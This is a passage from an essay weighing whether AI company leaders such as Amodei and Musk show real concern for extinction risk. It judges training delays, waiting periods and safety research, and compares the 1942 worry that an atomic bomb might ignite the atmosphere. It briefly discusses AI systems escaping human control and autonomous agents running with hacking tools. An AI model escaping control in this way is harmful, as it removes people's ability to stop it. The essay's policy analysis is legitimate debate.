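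The most worrying pattern is a high estimate of the risk combined with few precautions. Musk's 20% estimate and xAI's failing grade from outside reviewers may not fit this pattern as well as they seem to, because his estimate is about AI in general, and a low grade can reflect poor disclosure or a disagreement about what works. To infer indifference, we would need to know which precautions Musk turned down and why.

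### Applying the tests

Amodei has come close to answering the certainty test. He writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a stronger promise than saying he wouldn't release a system that was certain to kill everyone. But it doesn't cover the case where a person is sure that safe AI is possible and still thinks the system he is about to train has a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Nearly every builder would pass the certainty test anyway, for the same selfish reason as the marksman at the fair.

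The weight bound depends on how much danger a builder's own choice adds, and people disagree about that. Amodei thinks Anthropic makes AI safer overall, because other companies copy its good practices when they compete for staff and customers. If he believes that, the decision to build sets no ceiling on how much he values people's lives. He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that studied Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation, that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This estimate makes the acceleration harder to dismiss, but it doesn't measure how many safety practices rivals adopted because of Anthropic.

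Delays are easier to interpret. Suppose a company values a six-week lead as much as 150,000 lives, and thinks waiting six weeks will cut the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. If it waits, it shows that it values everyone's survival at 150 million lives or more, which is about 2% of the people alive today. If it thinks the wait will cut the risk by only a hundredth of a point, the minimum rises to 1.5 billion. So the less a company expects a delay to reduce the risk, the more concern it shows by accepting it, provided that waiting means giving up something it values.

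The leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Investors didn't seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Nobody at the company could have counted on that, and the shares may have risen for other reasons, but the rise means that the delay isn't obviously a sacrifice. Outsiders also can't tell whether the company would have needed some of the time anyway.

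The length of Anthropic's new waiting period has drawn more criticism. Amodei proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, but for now Anthropic will wait 14. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing to about 85 when he thinks it should stop the car.

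Anthropic has an understandable reason for the gap. Waiting 90 days alone would hurt it far more than waiting 90 days alongside everyone else, and might do less for safety. But the same reason could excuse almost any gap, even one of 89 days. Evidence that Anthropic chose 14 days because a longer wait would do no good would strengthen the reason, but Amodei presents the period as a small first step and an experiment.

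The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks there is an obvious, less harmful way to reach the goal. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the worrying systems are agents that run unsupervised for days with hacking tools and few restrictions, and that companies could stop developing them with "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue". If a builder agreed with him about the cost, believed in a 10% risk and still refused to stop, he would be giving human lives a weight close to zero at most. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably dispute the cost. Both hope to use more powerful models to work out how to make later ones safe, so they might think that giving up the most autonomous systems would reduce safety as well as revenue. That belief is convenient for them, and they need to be able to say what evidence would change their minds.

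The table sets the three tests against the main types of conduct.

| Conduct | Would they stop if disaster were certain? | How much weight do they give people's lives? | Are they looking for a safer way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying they would stop if AI couldn't be made safe | Yes, if sincere, but so would most people whose plans it would ruin | Unclear, because talk is cheap | Weak evidence that they are |
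| Safety research | Unclear | At least what it costs them, divided by the risk they expect it to remove, leaving out work that also sells products | Good evidence that they are |
| Publishing frameworks and disclosing incidents | Unclear | At least a little, since disclosure can cost business | Some evidence, if they then change what they do |
| Delaying training | Unclear, since a delay isn't a stop | At least the cost of the delay divided by the risk it removes | Good evidence, if they extend it when the work isn't finished |
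| Supporting binding limits on every company | Unclear | Possibly a lot, if the limits would cost them as much as their rivals | Good evidence, if they back actual bills |
| Dropping a promise to pause alone | Less clear than before | At most the benefit of going on divided by the risk that a pause would remove | Evidence against, unless they try to arrange a joint pause |
| Racing to train stronger systems | Unclear, since many who would stop at certainty will take a 10% risk | At most the extra benefit divided by the extra risk | Evidence against, if they know of a safer route |

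Nobody quoted here fits the description of the indifferent builder. The companies' conduct is consistent with full concern for humanity's survival in a bad situation, but also with much less concern.

### Whether the bomb would burn the sky

Like AI builders, physicists planning the atomic bomb wondered whether their project might kill everyone. At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could get hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released heat faster than the air lost it, the reaction would spread and burn off the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the discussions, took this seriously enough to travel to see his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who was also at the meeting, soon found mistakes in Teller's assumptions and concluded that the bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere.

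The most detailed report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946, a year after the first test. The physicists made assumptions that favoured ignition, and still found that the hot air would lose energy by radiation faster than fusion could supply it. But they concluded that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable".

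Compton later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of disaster had been above about three in a million. A chance that size still meant nearly 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people, but it is more than 30,000 times smaller than Hubinger's estimate. Bethe denied that there had ever been a real chance, so the figure may reflect Compton's views more than the physics. In his memoir, Compton wrote that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Many AI builders now reason the other way. Amodei, for example, says that one reason not to pause is the need to keep authoritarian states from building AI first.

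By most of the tests, the physicists showed proper concern about this particular danger. They looked for it before anyone could build a bomb, reported it to someone with the power to stop the work, and used pessimistic assumptions in their calculations. Just before the first nuclear test, Enrico Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy the whole world or only New Mexico. The physicists had checked the danger seriously, though a listener might have thought from his joke that he was indifferent to it.

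But the checkers all worked on the project, in secret, and the people whose lives were at stake had no say. Weapons physicists could also make serious mistakes. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients. And concern for humanity's survival didn't mean concern for every person's life, since the same project produced the bombs that killed more than 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

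AI companies now let some outsiders in, which is an improvement on 1942. But they have nothing like Bethe's calculation. No equation compares the ways an AI system could escape control with the ways people could stop it, and Hubinger admits that there is no plan yet. This doesn't prove that the companies are indifferent, because there is no such calculation for them to do. But it means they lack the best reason the physicists had for going ahead.

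### If the danger isn't real

The Next Web notes that many serious researchers put the risk far below Hubinger's figure, and that some put it at effectively zero. Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because he thinks their abilities are too uneven. The rapid improvement that METR measured is some evidence against his view, though a system can improve fast without becoming able to kill everyone. Other critics suspect that the companies are exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would protect them from competitors.

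Newport still accuses the companies of "disregard for the safety of the general public", and he can do so consistently, because blame depends on the risk people think they are taking. But if the critics who suspect exaggeration are right, the people giving the warnings don't believe what they say. They would then be guilty of frightening the public for money, but not of risking everyone's lives.

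A builder who sincerely thinks the risk is close to zero is not knowingly gambling either, and his failure to take precautions may not reflect how much he cares. Whether it does depends on how he came to think so. Some sceptics have studied the arguments and found them weak. But if a founder has merely noticed that scepticism is good for business, and has never asked Hubinger or anyone like him what they fear, he is in much the same position as Simons's arsonist who switched off the video feed.
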